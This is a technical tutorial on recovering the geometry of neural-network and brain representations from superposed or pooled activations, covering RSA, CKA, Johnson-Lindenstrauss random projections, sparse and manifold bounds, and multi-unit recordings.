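# Estimating the geometry of neural network representations from pooled or superposed activations

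## What does it mean to recover geometry from mixed activations?

A neural network processes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, and each number is the activity of one unit, or neuron. For every input, a layer with $m$ units produces $m$ numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in activation space, a space with one axis per unit. This point is the input's activation vector, $y$.

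Neuroscientists describe brain regions in the same way, with one axis per biological neuron. In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) use the title phrase to mean the arrangement of the points, that is, which inputs lie close together or far apart and how they cluster. If a region places all animals near one another and far from all tools, a later region can easily group the animals together despite their differences.

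Mixing makes this arrangement hard to measure. An electrode in a brain often picks up several neurons, so each recorded number is a sum of their activity. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit separately, but one unit often carries several unrelated pieces of information. If nobody separates the parts first, how much of the geometry survives in these mixtures depends on which geometry one wants.

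### Distances between four inputs

Suppose a layer with two units responds to four inputs with activation vectors $y_1=(5,0)$, $y_2=(0,5)$, $y_3=(3,4)$ and $y_4=(5,5)$. The distance between the activations for inputs 1 and 3 is $\sqrt{(5-3)^2+(0-4)^2}=\sqrt{20}\approx 4.47$. The distances for all pairs of inputs form a table called the dissimilarity matrix.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
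|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0 | 7.07 | 4.47 | 5.00 |
| Input 2 | 7.07 | 0 | 3.16 | 5.00 |
| Input 3 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 0 | 2.24 |
| Input 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 0 |

The similarity matrix $K$ holds inner products instead, $K_{ij}=y_i^\top y_j$. For inputs 3 and 4, the entry is $3\cdot5+4\cdot5=35$. The inner products determine the distances, since $\|y_i-y_j\|^2=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}$. For these two inputs, the squared distance is $25+50-70=5$, so the distance is $\sqrt5\approx2.24$.

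Neither table records which unit had which activation. Rotating all four points together, or swapping the two units, leaves every entry unchanged. Kriegeskorte and Kievit therefore recommend comparing tables of distances for systems such as a brain region and a computer model. Comparing activity patterns directly would require a map from neurons to model units, which is difficult to establish.

### Features and superposition

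Many researchers assume that the activation vector a layer produces encodes a set of underlying variables called features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives examples ranging from curves in an image to the difference between singular and plural words. Elhage, Hume and colleagues found no definition of "feature" that satisfied them, so they used a provisional one. They are more exact about the encoding, hypothesizing that each feature has its own direction in activation space and that the layer adds up the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. Under this hypothesis, features may be complicated functions of the input, but the activations are a linear function of the features.

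The layer's activation vector is $y=Az$, where the feature vector $z$ lists the strengths of $n$ features and column $k$ of the encoding matrix $A$ is the direction $a_k$ of feature $k$. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as the case in which the layer encodes more features than it has units ($n > m$).

At most two directions in a plane can be mutually perpendicular, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others, which causes interference. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with five features whose directions form a regular pentagon in a plane. When features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, projecting the activation vector onto direction 1 gives 1.31, because neighbouring directions are only 72° apart and feature 2 contributes the extra 0.31. A network can tolerate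 such errors if features are sparse, meaning that most are zero on any given input, because sparse features are rarely active together and a nonlinear step can filter out small errors. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions, the networks trained on dense features kept only the two most important ones, at right angles, while those trained on sparse features stored more of them in overlapping directions.

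Superposition is easily confused with polysemanticity, which means only that a unit responds to several features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a rotation to distinguish them. If two features each have their own unit and both feature directions are rotated by 45°, each unit responds to both features, but the directions remain perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Reversing the rotation gives each feature its own unit again. No rotation can separate three features in a plane this way. Besides a count of features, the paper's definition of superposition requires that some decoder can recover each feature to within a stated tolerance.

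The difference matters for geometry because polysemanticity alone does not distort distances. The 45° rotation changes the activity of both units but not the dissimilarity matrix.

### What overlap does to the distances

The inner product of two activation vectors follows from $y=Az$ in one line, which Liu and colleagues make the basis of their analysis:

$$y_i^\top y_j=(Az_i)^\top(Az_j)=z_i^\top A^\top A\,z_j=z_i^\top G\,z_j,\qquad G=A^\top A.$$

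The matrix $G=A^\top A$ is the Gram matrix of the encoding. Entry $G_{kl}$ is the inner product of feature directions $k$ and $l$, so the off-diagonal entries are the overlaps. If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, $G$ is the identity and the activations reproduce the geometry of the features exactly. Under superposition, $G$ cannot be the identity, because it has rank at most $m<n$ and the $n$ by $n$ identity has rank $n$. Distances between activations also depend on $G$, since $\|y_i-y_j\|^2=(z_i-z_j)^\top G(z_i-z_j)$.

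The four inputs above can serve again. Suppose the layer encodes three features with directions $a_1=(1,0)$, $a_2=(0,1)$ and $a_3=(0.6,0.8)$. Then

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.6\\0&1&0.8\\0.6&0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let input 1 contain only feature 1, input 2 only feature 2, input 3 only feature 3, and input 4 both features 1 and 2, each at strength 5. Multiplying by $A$ gives the activation vectors in the first table.

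| Pair | Activation distance | Feature distance | Activation inner product | Feature inner product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 4.47 | 7.07 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 3 | 3.16 | 7.07 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 and 4 | 2.24 | 8.66 | 35 | 0 |

Inputs 3 and 4 have no features in common and are the farthest apart in feature space, but they are the closest pair in activation space. Their inner product of 35 comes entirely from overlaps between features. Features 1 and 3 contribute $0.6\cdot25$, and features 2 and 3 contribute $0.8\cdot25$. The activations and the distances between them are exact, so the discrepancy is not due to measurement error.

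This example is probably more extreme than a real layer, because the directions can be nearly perpendicular when there are thousands of units. The term $z_i^\top G z_j$ is still present in a layer of any size.

### Pooled readouts

An electrode adds a further layer of mixing. *A fully automatic multichannel neural spike sorting algorithm* explains that one electrode ordinarily detects the spikes, or brief electrical pulses, of several nearby neurons, and this recording is called "multi-unit" activity. Each neuron's contribution depends on how often and how strongly it fires and on its distance from the electrode tip, according to *Multiunit Frontal Eye Field Activity Codes the Visuomotor Transformation*, a study of a brain region involved in eye movements. To a first approximation, each channel records a weighted sum of unit activities. With $q$ channels, $r=Wy$, where row $c$ of the $q$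 by $m$ matrix $W$ holds the weights of channel $c$.

A single channel that adds the two units in the example gives readings of 5, 5, 7 and 10 for the four inputs. Inputs 1 and 2 become indistinguishable, even though they are the most distant pair in activation space. A second channel that subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 gives readings of 5, −5, −1 and 0. In the plane of these two channels, every distance is $\sqrt2$ times its value in the first table. Together the channels recover the geometry of $y$ up to a common scale, although neither isolates a unit.

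These two channels do not recover the geometry of $z$. Inputs 3 and 4 are again the closest pair, though they are the farthest apart in feature space. Every channel is a weighted sum of the same two units, so the four inputs always lie in a plane, whereas their feature vectors need three dimensions. Adding channels could stretch this plane and change which pair is closest, but no choice of weights would restore the feature distances.

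Both equations, $r=Wy$ and $y=Az$, describe linear compressions when the output is shorter than the input, and the same algebra applies to both. Pooled inner products are $y_i^\top W^\top W y_j$, or $z_i^\top A^\top W^\top W A z_j$ in terms of features. With pooled recordings, the goal is usually to learn the geometry of $y$, whereas with superposition the investigator already has all of $y$ and wants the geometry of $z$. A pooling scheme can be tested on an artificial network, where every unit is available for comparison. The investigator may also be able to choose $W$, and for random weights there are theorems on how many sums suffice. In superposition, the matrix $A$ is learned during training and is not known, and there is no finer recording to check the answer against.

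An estimator can therefore recover one target but not the other from the same data, so anyone who claims to have "recovered the geometry" needs to say which target they mean.

### Three summary numbers

A table for $P$ inputs has $P(P-1)/2$ distinct pairs, and researchers usually reduce it to a single figure.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems. One records both systems' responses to the same inputs, builds a matrix for each, and correlates the entries. If $u$ and $v$ list the entries above the diagonal of the two matrices, the score is the Pearson correlation

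$$\mathrm{RSA}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(u)\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}}.$$

The entries can be distances or inner products, and some users correlate ranks instead. In the example, we treat the activations as one system and the features as the other. The correlation between the two inner-product columns of the table is 0.33, while the correlation between the two distance columns is −0.48, mostly because of inputs 3 and 4. On a data set this small, the choice between inner products and distances can change the sign of the result.

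Linear centered kernel alignment (linear CKA) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It first subtracts each unit's mean over the inputs, which moves the cloud of points to the origin, and then measures the overlap of the two similarity matrices. Writing $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the matrices after centring,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}\tilde L_{ij}^2}}.$$

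Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator can also be computed from pairs of units, one from each system. For each pair, the products of the units' centred activities are summed over the inputs, and the squares of these sums are then added up. This makes small cases easy to do by hand. For example, if one system places four inputs at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and another does the same with the first unit doubled, the sums are 4 for the first units, 2 for the second units and 0 for the other pairs. The numerator is therefore $4^2+2^2=20$. The denominator is $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\cdot\sqrt{8^2+2^2}\approx23.3$, so CKA is 0.86. If the second system had instead rotated the points or doubled both units, CKA would be 1.

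Linear CKA between the activations and features in the running example is 0.55, which differs from the two earlier results on the same data. In *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, Williams (2024) attributes such disagreements largely to the centring step and shows that RSA and CKA are nearly the same measure once RSA includes it.

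The participation ratio describes one system rather than a pair. It starts from the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\lambda_2,\dots$ of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal axes of the cloud of points:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $D$. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call it a soft count, because a tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the matrix rank by one. The four points $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm1)$ have equal variance on both axes and a ratio of 2. Doubling the first unit's activations makes its variance four times the second's, and the ratio falls to $(4+1)^2/(16+1)\approx1.47$. In the running example, the ratio is 1.6 for the activations and 2.1 for the features.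 The two targets must differ here too, because the ratio for activations in two units can never exceed 2.

### A choice hidden in every distance

All these numbers depend on the ordinary inner product on activation space, and Cain (2026) argues in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* that nothing in the network's function favours that choice. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged but can change distances and angles. When Cain did this to a small trained classifier of handwritten digits, its predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of inputs changed by 0.13 on average, and the old and new sets of ten nearest neighbours shared only about 72% of their combined members. On a small image network, the cosines changed by 0.05 and the neighbour overlap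 was again about 72%.

Kornblith and colleagues had considered this freedom and chose not to make their measure invariant to it. A score that is unchanged by every invertible transformation cannot distinguish between full-rank representations once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Gradient descent is also sensitive to scale, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar large principal components, which suggests that the scale of a direction carries information. These reasons seem good enough to justify measuring ordinary distances, but Cain's result limits how they can be interpreted. The distances describe the trained network, and another network could compute the same function with different distances.

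### Reasons to leave the parts mixed

If overlap between features distorts the distances, one remedy is to isolate the features and measure those. Neuroscientists have long isolated the neurons recorded by an electrode through spike sorting, which assigns each recorded pulse to a cell. *Bypassing spike sorting* reports that current algorithms still need manual supervision and that different sorters agree poorly on the units in the same high-density recording. For artificial networks, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a longer code. Liu and colleagues, who favour the method, acknowledge that autoencoders trained on identical data can learn different sets of features.

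Some questions also don't require isolation. How many dimensions a population's responses occupy and whether two brain regions separate the same categories both depend on the whole cloud of responses. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) goes further and treats the overlaps as meaningful, because the angles between feature directions reflect how concepts relate, and a list of independent features discards those angles. On that view, the 35 between inputs 3 and 4 might be information about features 1, 2 and 3 and not only interference, but we can't tell from the number alone.

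If neural responses lie on a low-dimensional surface in the high-dimensional space of neurons, pooled recordings may preserve the surface's shape with a modest number of random sums, even when no one knows what each neuron did. The frontal eye field study found its multi-unit results broadly consistent with this idea, with caveats.

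## How many random sums are needed to preserve distances?

In the two-unit layer, two channels (the sum and the difference of the units) recovered every distance. Exact recovery in a layer with 10,000 units can require 10,000 channels, but far fewer are enough if the weights are random and small errors are acceptable. This follows from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. *An Elementary Proof of a Theorem of Johnson and Lindenstrauss* (Dasgupta and Gupta, 2003) gives a short proof with explicit constants.

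The lemma applies to any $P$ points, which here are the activation vectors for $P$ inputs. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the number of channels satisfies

$$q\;\ge\;\frac{4\ln P}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3},$$

then some $q$ by $m$ weight matrix $W$ keeps the squared distance between every pair of inputs within the tolerance:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\|y_i-y_j\|^2\;\le\;\|Wy_i-Wy_j\|^2\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\,\|y_i-y_j\|^2 .$$

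The number of units $m$ does not appear in the bound, and neither does the arrangement of the points.

### The proof

Dasgupta and Gupta project the points onto a random subspace. The algebra is simpler if each weight is drawn independently from a normal distribution, a variant they credit to Indyk and Motwani.

Start with one channel and one pair of inputs. Let $\Delta=y_i-y_j$ be the difference between the two activation vectors. The channel's two readings differ by $\sum_u w_u\Delta_u$, and the square of this is

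$$\Big(\sum_u w_u\Delta_u\Big)^2=\sum_u w_u^2\Delta_u^2+\sum_{u\ne v}w_uw_v\Delta_u\Delta_v .$$

If the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the first sum averages to $\|\Delta\|^2$ and the second averages to zero. The squared difference in a single random sum is therefore an unbiased estimate of the squared distance. Inputs 1 and 3 of the earlier example differ by $(2,-4)$, so their squared distance is 20. If each weight is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the channel is equally likely to add the units or subtract them, apart from an overall sign. Adding gives a squared difference of $(-2)^2=4$ and subtracting gives $6^2=36$, which average to 20. An electrode's weights are all positive, so its second sum does not average to zero.

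With normal weights, a single channel gives a poor estimate of the squared distance, because the typical error (the standard deviation) is $\sqrt2$ times the squared distance. Averaging $q$ independent channels divides this error by $\sqrt q$, so the relative error is $\sqrt{2/q}$, or 14% for 100 channels. Scaling all the weights in $W$ by $1/\sqrt q$ makes the squared distance between outputs equal to this average.

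Large errors become rare very quickly as $q$ grows. Markov's inequality, applied to the exponential of the sum of squares, bounds the probability that the estimate exceeds the truth by a factor of more than $1+\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr\big[\text{estimate}\ge(1+\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2\big]\;\le\;e^{-\frac q2\left(\varepsilon-\ln(1+\varepsilon)\right)}\;\le\;e^{-\frac q2\left(\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3\right)} .$$

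The same bound applies to the probability that an estimate is too low by that fraction. Substituting the lemma's value of $q$ into the exponent gives $e^{-2\ln P}=1/P^2$, so a given pair fails in either direction with probability at most $2/P^2$.

The last step covers all pairs at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. There are $P(P-1)/2$ pairs, so the sum is at most $1-1/P$. A random $W$ therefore works for every pair with probability at least $1/P$, which proves that a suitable $W$ exists. The logarithm in the bound comes from this step, because the number of pairs grows as $P^2$ while each pair's failure probability falls exponentially with $q$.

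A success probability of $1/P$ is small, so Dasgupta and Gupta raise it by drawing a new projection on the order of $P$ times. Checking whether a draw succeeded requires the original activations, so someone who has only the pooled readings would do better to add channels. For 1,000 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the same argument shows that increasing the number of channels from 1,595 to about 1,940 gives at least a 95% chance of success on the first draw.

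### Worst pair and typical pair

The lemma asks for the following numbers of channels.

| Inputs | 20% tolerance | 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,063 | 3,948 |
| 1,000 | 1,595 | 5,921 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,189 | 11,842 |

The number of sums needed only doubles when the inputs increase from a thousand to a million, but it nearly quadruples when the tolerance is halved. The tolerance applies to squared distances, so 20% corresponds to roughly 10% on the distances themselves. For a layer with fewer than 1,595 units, the middle row offers no advantage over reading every unit, which takes fewer channels and has no error.

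The guarantee requires many more channels than the 100 that give a typical error of 14%, because it has to cover all 499,500 pairs, and in a sample of that size some errors will be several standard deviations out. With 1,595 channels, the typical error on a squared distance is only 3.5%, so a 20% error is more than five times the typical one.

The inequalities in the proof are also loose. The exact distribution of the estimate (chi-squared, for normal weights) shows that a single draw of 1,595 channels keeps the squared distances of all pairs within 20% of their true values with a probability of at least 97%, while the lemma's proof guarantees only 0.1%. With about 1,200 channels, an average of one pair would fall outside that tolerance. With 100 channels, about 85% of the pairs are within 20%, but the squared distance of the most distorted pair is likely to be overestimated by around 80%.

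The number of channels an investigator needs depends on the use. One bad estimate can make a search for the closest pair in a set of inputs return the wrong pair, so the worst-case error matters. A rough picture of which categories lie near each other averages over many pairs, so a few hundred channels may be enough.

Similarity matrices need a different version of the result because they hold inner products. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) states that for vectors of length at most 1, $q\ge12\ln P/(\varepsilon^2-\varepsilon^3)$ normal channels keep every inner product within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, with probability at least $1-1/P$. For 1,000 inputs and $\varepsilon=0.2$, that is about 2,600 channels. This bound is on absolute error, so small similarities are the hardest to estimate relative to their size. For example, two perpendicular unit vectors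 have an inner product of 0, but 100 channels will typically give an estimate of about 0.1 or −0.1.

Better-chosen weights can't improve on the lemma in general. Larsen and Nelson, in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction*, prove that for some sets of points in $m$ dimensions, every linear map that preserves distances needs on the order of $\min\{m,\varepsilon^{-2}\ln m\}$ channels. The number of points in these sets grows only polynomially with $m$. Reading every unit takes $m$ channels and a random projection takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}\ln m$, so for such data no linear map improves on the better of the two by more than a constant factor.

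### Sparse vectors

Real activations usually have more structure than these worst cases, and the union bound does not use that structure. It counts every pair as a separate chance of failure, but two pairs whose differences point in the same direction always have the same relative error. If all inputs lie on a line, for example, any single channel that is not perpendicular to the line preserves the whole geometry up to scale. The number of sums needed depends on how much the directions of the differences vary, which can be little even for a set with infinitely many points.

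A flat subspace of dimension $d$ is the simplest case. Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, summarise an argument by Baraniuk and colleagues. Since both the projection and the subspace are linear, it is enough to preserve the lengths of unit vectors. About $(12/\varepsilon)^d$ of these, suitably spaced, lie close to all the others, and if the projection preserves this finite set to within $\varepsilon/2$, it preserves the entire subspace to within $\varepsilon$. The union bound over the finite set gives

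$$q\;\ge\;\frac{16\left[d\ln(12/\varepsilon)+\ln(2/p)\right]}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $p$ is the permitted probability of failure. The requirement grows in proportion to $d$ and does not depend on the number of inputs. Lahiri and colleagues apply $\varepsilon$ to the distance and not to its square, so their 20% is a looser tolerance than the 20% in the table above.

Sparse vectors form a collection of flat subspaces. A vector is $k$-sparse if at most $k$ of its $n$ entries are nonzero. Fixing which $s$ entries may be nonzero defines an $s$-dimensional subspace, and there are at most $(en/s)^s$ ways to fix them. Adding the logarithm of this count, $s\ln(en/s)$, to the bracket above extends the guarantee to all of the subspaces together. The resulting guarantee is the restricted isometry property, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Enhanced Expressive Power and Fast Training of Neural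 Networks by Random Projections*, write as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\|x\|\;\le\;\|Wx\|\;\le\;(1+\varepsilon)\|x\|\quad\text{for every } s\text{-sparse } x .$$

The difference between two $k$-sparse vectors has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so the property with $s=2k$ covers all distances among $k$-sparse vectors. A matrix of independent normal weights has this property with high probability once $q$ is of order $k\ln(n/k)$. Cai and colleagues add that the same number of normal channels suffices if the vectors become sparse only after some rotation, and the investigator does not need to know the rotation.

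The phrase "of order $k\ln(n/k)$" leaves out a large constant. With 10,000 entries, 10 of them active, $k\ln(n/k)$ is only 69. Carrying the constants through the argument above, with 20% distortion and a 5% chance of failure, gives about 92,000 channels, roughly nine times the number of entries. The theorem shows how the number of channels needed scales, but simulation gives a better estimate of the number itself.

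The same theorem applies to superposition, with the encoding matrix $A$ in place of $W$. Liu and colleagues note that a random normal $A$ has the restricted isometry property with high probability when the number of units $m$ is of order $k\ln(n/k)$. In such a layer, distances between activations $y$ would approximate distances between sparse feature vectors $z$. The layer with three features and two units preserves distances far less well, since its encoding shrinks the distance between inputs 3 and 4 to 26% of its value in feature space.

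It is hard to establish whether a trained layer comes close. Training does not draw $A$ at random. According to Cai and colleagues, computing the best $\varepsilon$ for a given matrix is strongly NP-hard, so nobody can simply check a large encoding matrix, even a known one. Methods for recovering the sparse vector itself also rely on this property, and they need $A$ too. The property does not guarantee a high RSA score, because that score depends on the differences between distances, and errors within the tolerance can be as large as those differences.

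### Smooth manifolds

Activations may also vary smoothly with a few properties of the input. If an object rotates in front of a camera, the activation vectors trace a closed curve, which is one-dimensional however many units the layer has. Such curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called manifolds. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) explains that a random projection often preserves much of a manifold's structure once $q$ passes a critical value, which depends more on the manifold's own dimension than on the number of units.

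Baraniuk and Wakin proved a guarantee of this kind in 2009. In the form that Cai and colleagues give, a $d$-dimensional manifold in a space of $m$ units needs a number of channels of order

$$\frac{d\,\ln\!\big(mVR/(\tau\varepsilon)\big)\,\ln(1/p)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the manifold's volume, and $\tau$ is the radius of the thickest tube that can surround the manifold without intersecting itself. $\tau$ is small if the manifold bends sharply or passes close to itself. $R$ describes how many points it takes to cover the manifold at a given spacing. The number of random sums needed scales with the manifold's dimension but grows only logarithmically with its volume and curvature.

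Experiments are hard to plan with these results because $\tau$ and $R$ are very hard to compute and the constants are in the thousands. Lahiri and colleagues avoided both problems by studying random manifolds with known statistics. In their model, each unit's activation is a smooth random function of $d$ intrinsic coordinates, and its values at two points become nearly uncorrelated when the points are much farther apart along any coordinate than a set correlation length. To calculate the manifold's volume, $\mathcal V$, they divide its extent along each coordinate by the correlation length for that coordinate and multiply the results. This volume is roughly the number of patches that can bend independently.

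Their proof cuts the manifold into small cells and treats two kinds of pairs separately. For two points in different cells, the line between them is nearly parallel to the line between the cells' centres, so its error is nearly the same. For two points in the same cell, the line between them is nearly parallel to the flat tangent plane at the cell's centre, and the subspace result covers it. A union bound over the finite number of cells and pairs of cells then yields

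$$q\;\lesssim\;\frac{16\left(\ln\mathcal V+\ln(1/p)+d\,\ln\!\left[\dfrac{9\sqrt3\,e\,m}{\varepsilon\sqrt d}\right]\right)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

as an upper limit on the number of channels that are necessary. The limit is approximate, since the derivation neglects unusually shaped manifolds, whose probability falls exponentially with $m$.

Lahiri and colleagues then did what the earlier work had made impractical and compared the theory with simulations. They generated random manifolds in 1,000 dimensions, applied 100 random projections for each number of channels between 4 and 200, and recorded the worst distortion over the manifold each time. From these records they found the smallest $q$ that kept the worst distortion within 20% in 95% of projections. The results followed a simple rule:

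$$q\;\approx\;\frac{1.2\ln\mathcal V+2.5\,d}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For a curve ten correlation lengths long in a layer of 1,000 units, at the same 20% and 95%, the formulas give very different numbers of sums. The table includes a 2011 bound by Verma, which guarantees only that lengths measured along the manifold are preserved, a weaker requirement. The first two rows underestimate the bounds because Lahiri and colleagues could compute only limits on the geometric quantities in those bounds.

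| Source of the number | Channels |
|---|---|
| Baraniuk and Wakin's bound | over 1,100,000 |
| Verma's bound | over 42,000 |
| Bound of Lahiri and colleagues | about 7,000 |
| Rule fitted to their simulations | about 130 |

The new bound is more than 100 times tighter than Baraniuk and Wakin's, but it is still about fifty times too high for this layer. All three bounds exceed the number of units in the layer, so none of them gives a reason to try compressing it, even though 130 random sums are enough.

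Lahiri and colleagues trace the excess to two steps. The subspace result allows a distortion of about $4\sqrt{d/q}$, whereas random matrix theory predicts a typical value of $\sqrt{d/q}$, and squaring this ratio of 4 gives the factor of 16. The proof also covers tangent planes that twist in any direction in the full space, although the manifold's planes twist in only some directions. Covering every direction adds the term with $\ln(m/\varepsilon)$, which the simulations suggest is unnecessary.

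The fitted rule seems the most useful guide available for choosing $q$, but it comes from simulations of noiseless, low-dimensional manifolds with roughly uniform curvature. A layer's activations can have sharp corners or separate clusters, which these simulations don't include.

### Random projection in network studies

Researchers who analyse artificial networks mostly use random projection to save memory. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) compared hundreds of image networks with brain recordings and human similarity judgments, and had to keep the activations of many layers for each network. They reduced every layer above 4,096 dimensions to 4,096 channels with a sparse random projection, in which most weights are zero and the rest are plus or minus a constant. For a layer of $D$ dimensions, a fraction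 $1/\sqrt D$ of the weights are nonzero, so each channel sums about $\sqrt D$ activations. The first layer of their main network has 290,400 dimensions, so each of its channels sums about 540 activations.

With 4,096 channels, the typical error on a squared distance is about 2.2% when the two images differ across many units. Sparse weights are less reliable when the difference is concentrated in a few units. In the extreme case, where two images differ in only one unit of the first layer, most channels do not include that unit, and the typical error rises to 36%. Differences between natural images are probably spread widely enough that this does not matter much.

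For RSA, Mehta and Bonner used the projected activations only to choose which layer to compare with each brain region. They then extracted the chosen layer again at full size and computed the reported score from that, which confines the projection error to the choice of layer. This precaution matters more than one would expect from the 2.2%, because their dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between two activation patterns, and a correlation subtracts each pattern's mean over units. Random weights with mean zero produce readings whose mean is near zero, so the correlation between projected patterns approximates the cosine between the original patterns with their means left in. Many of the layers come after a step that sets negative values to zero, so their means are well above zero and this cosine can differ considerably from the correlation between the original patterns. Subtracting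 each pattern's mean before projecting would close this gap, but adding channels would not.

In a second analysis, Mehta and Bonner used regression to predict each brain measurement from the network's activations. They used the projected activations in the final fit as well, so the published scores include any error from the projection.

Random projection can also serve as a control. *Beyond Compression* (2026) examines how CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, changes the information in its visual features when it maps them to a shorter vector. To estimate how much of that change would occur under any map to fewer dimensions, the paper averages results over 20 random projections to the same length, each with perpendicular channels of equal weight. Perpendicular channels are slightly more accurate than independent ones, and their error falls to zero when there are as many channels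 as dimensions.

Measured errors are easier to find for weights than for activations. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) tracks the training of two small language models using inner products between successive weight changes, each a vector with more than 100 million entries. For windows of ten changes, 100 random channels gave mean relative errors of 7.4% and 5.7% for the two models, and 500 channels gave 3.0% and 3.1%. In theory, using five times as many channels divides the error by $\sqrt5$, which would give 3.3% and 2.5%. The measured errors are reasonably close to these values, which supports the claim that accuracy does not depend on the number of entries in the original vectors. However, ten vectors make only 45 pairs, so this is a mild test of the worst case.

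Investigators can't always choose random weights. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines what outsiders can learn about a language model when they can't access its internals. Some providers reveal the log-probabilities of a few candidate next tokens (words or pieces of words). The difference between two of these log-probabilities equals the inner product of the model's last-layer activation vector with a fixed direction, so it is a readout channel in the sense of $r=Wy$. For yes-or-no questions, the paper compares two models by the squared correlation of these readings. One channel reveals little of the full geometry, and the paper notes that two models' representations may still be similar in weaker ways when the correlation is low.

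More tokens would supply more channels, but these would not work as well as random ones. Pooled inner products depend on $W^\top W$, which approaches a multiple of the identity as the number of channels grows if the weights are independent with mean zero. Token directions are learned and probably favour some parts of activation space, in which case $W^\top W$ approaches a matrix that is not a multiple of the identity. Adding tokens would then reduce the random error but not the resulting bias.

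## Do pooled measurements preserve geometry in practice?

With electrodes and brain scanners, as with token log-probabilities, the investigator can't draw the weights at random. Anatomy determines which neurons an electrode picks up, and each of them can only add to the signal, so no weight is negative. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) mixes far more neurons. It tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, up to 4 mm wide, and each voxel reflects the average activity of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds. The guarantees for zero-mean random weights don't apply to either instrument.

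### Several neurons on one electrode

Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting*, asked whether studies of whole populations need spike sorting. Sorting 100 channels by hand can take a skilled researcher several hours. The alternative is to count each time an electrode's voltage crosses a threshold. This count pools the spikes of all the neurons near the electrode, including small spikes, known as "hash", that can't be assigned to a particular neuron.

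They began with a simulation, where the true geometry is available for comparison. Each simulated neuron responds to a single variable, an angle $\theta$ such as the direction of a reach, by firing at the rate

$$r_i(\theta)=r_0\,e^{a_i\cos(\theta-\varphi_i)} .$$

Here $r_0$ is a baseline rate, $\varphi_i$ is the angle that neuron $i$ prefers, and $a_i$ is the strength of its preference. As $\theta$ goes once around the circle, the rates of all the neurons trace a closed curve in activation space. Each neuron has a random two-dimensional vector whose direction sets $\varphi_i$ and whose length sets $a_i$. There are 200 channels. A parameter $\rho$ controls the correlation between the vectors of neurons on the same channel, and the vectors of neurons on different channels are independent.

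Trautmann and colleagues measured how much pooling distorted the curve by comparing the distance between every pair of points before and after pooling. They rescaled all the pooled distances by one common factor, chosen to give the best match, and defined the distortion $\varepsilon$ as the largest remaining fractional error. The average pair's error is considerably smaller than this worst case.

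With six neurons per channel, the pooled curve closely resembled the true one at $\rho=0.8$ and at $\rho=0$, but not at $\rho=-0.2$. If $k$ vectors have variance 1 in each coordinate and each pair has correlation $\rho$, their sum has variance $k[1+(k-1)\rho]$. For six neurons, this is 30 at $\rho=0.8$, 6 at $\rho=0$ and 0 at $\rho=-0.2$, the lowest correlation that every pair of six neurons can share. At that value the preferences cancel, so the channel hardly responds to the angle.

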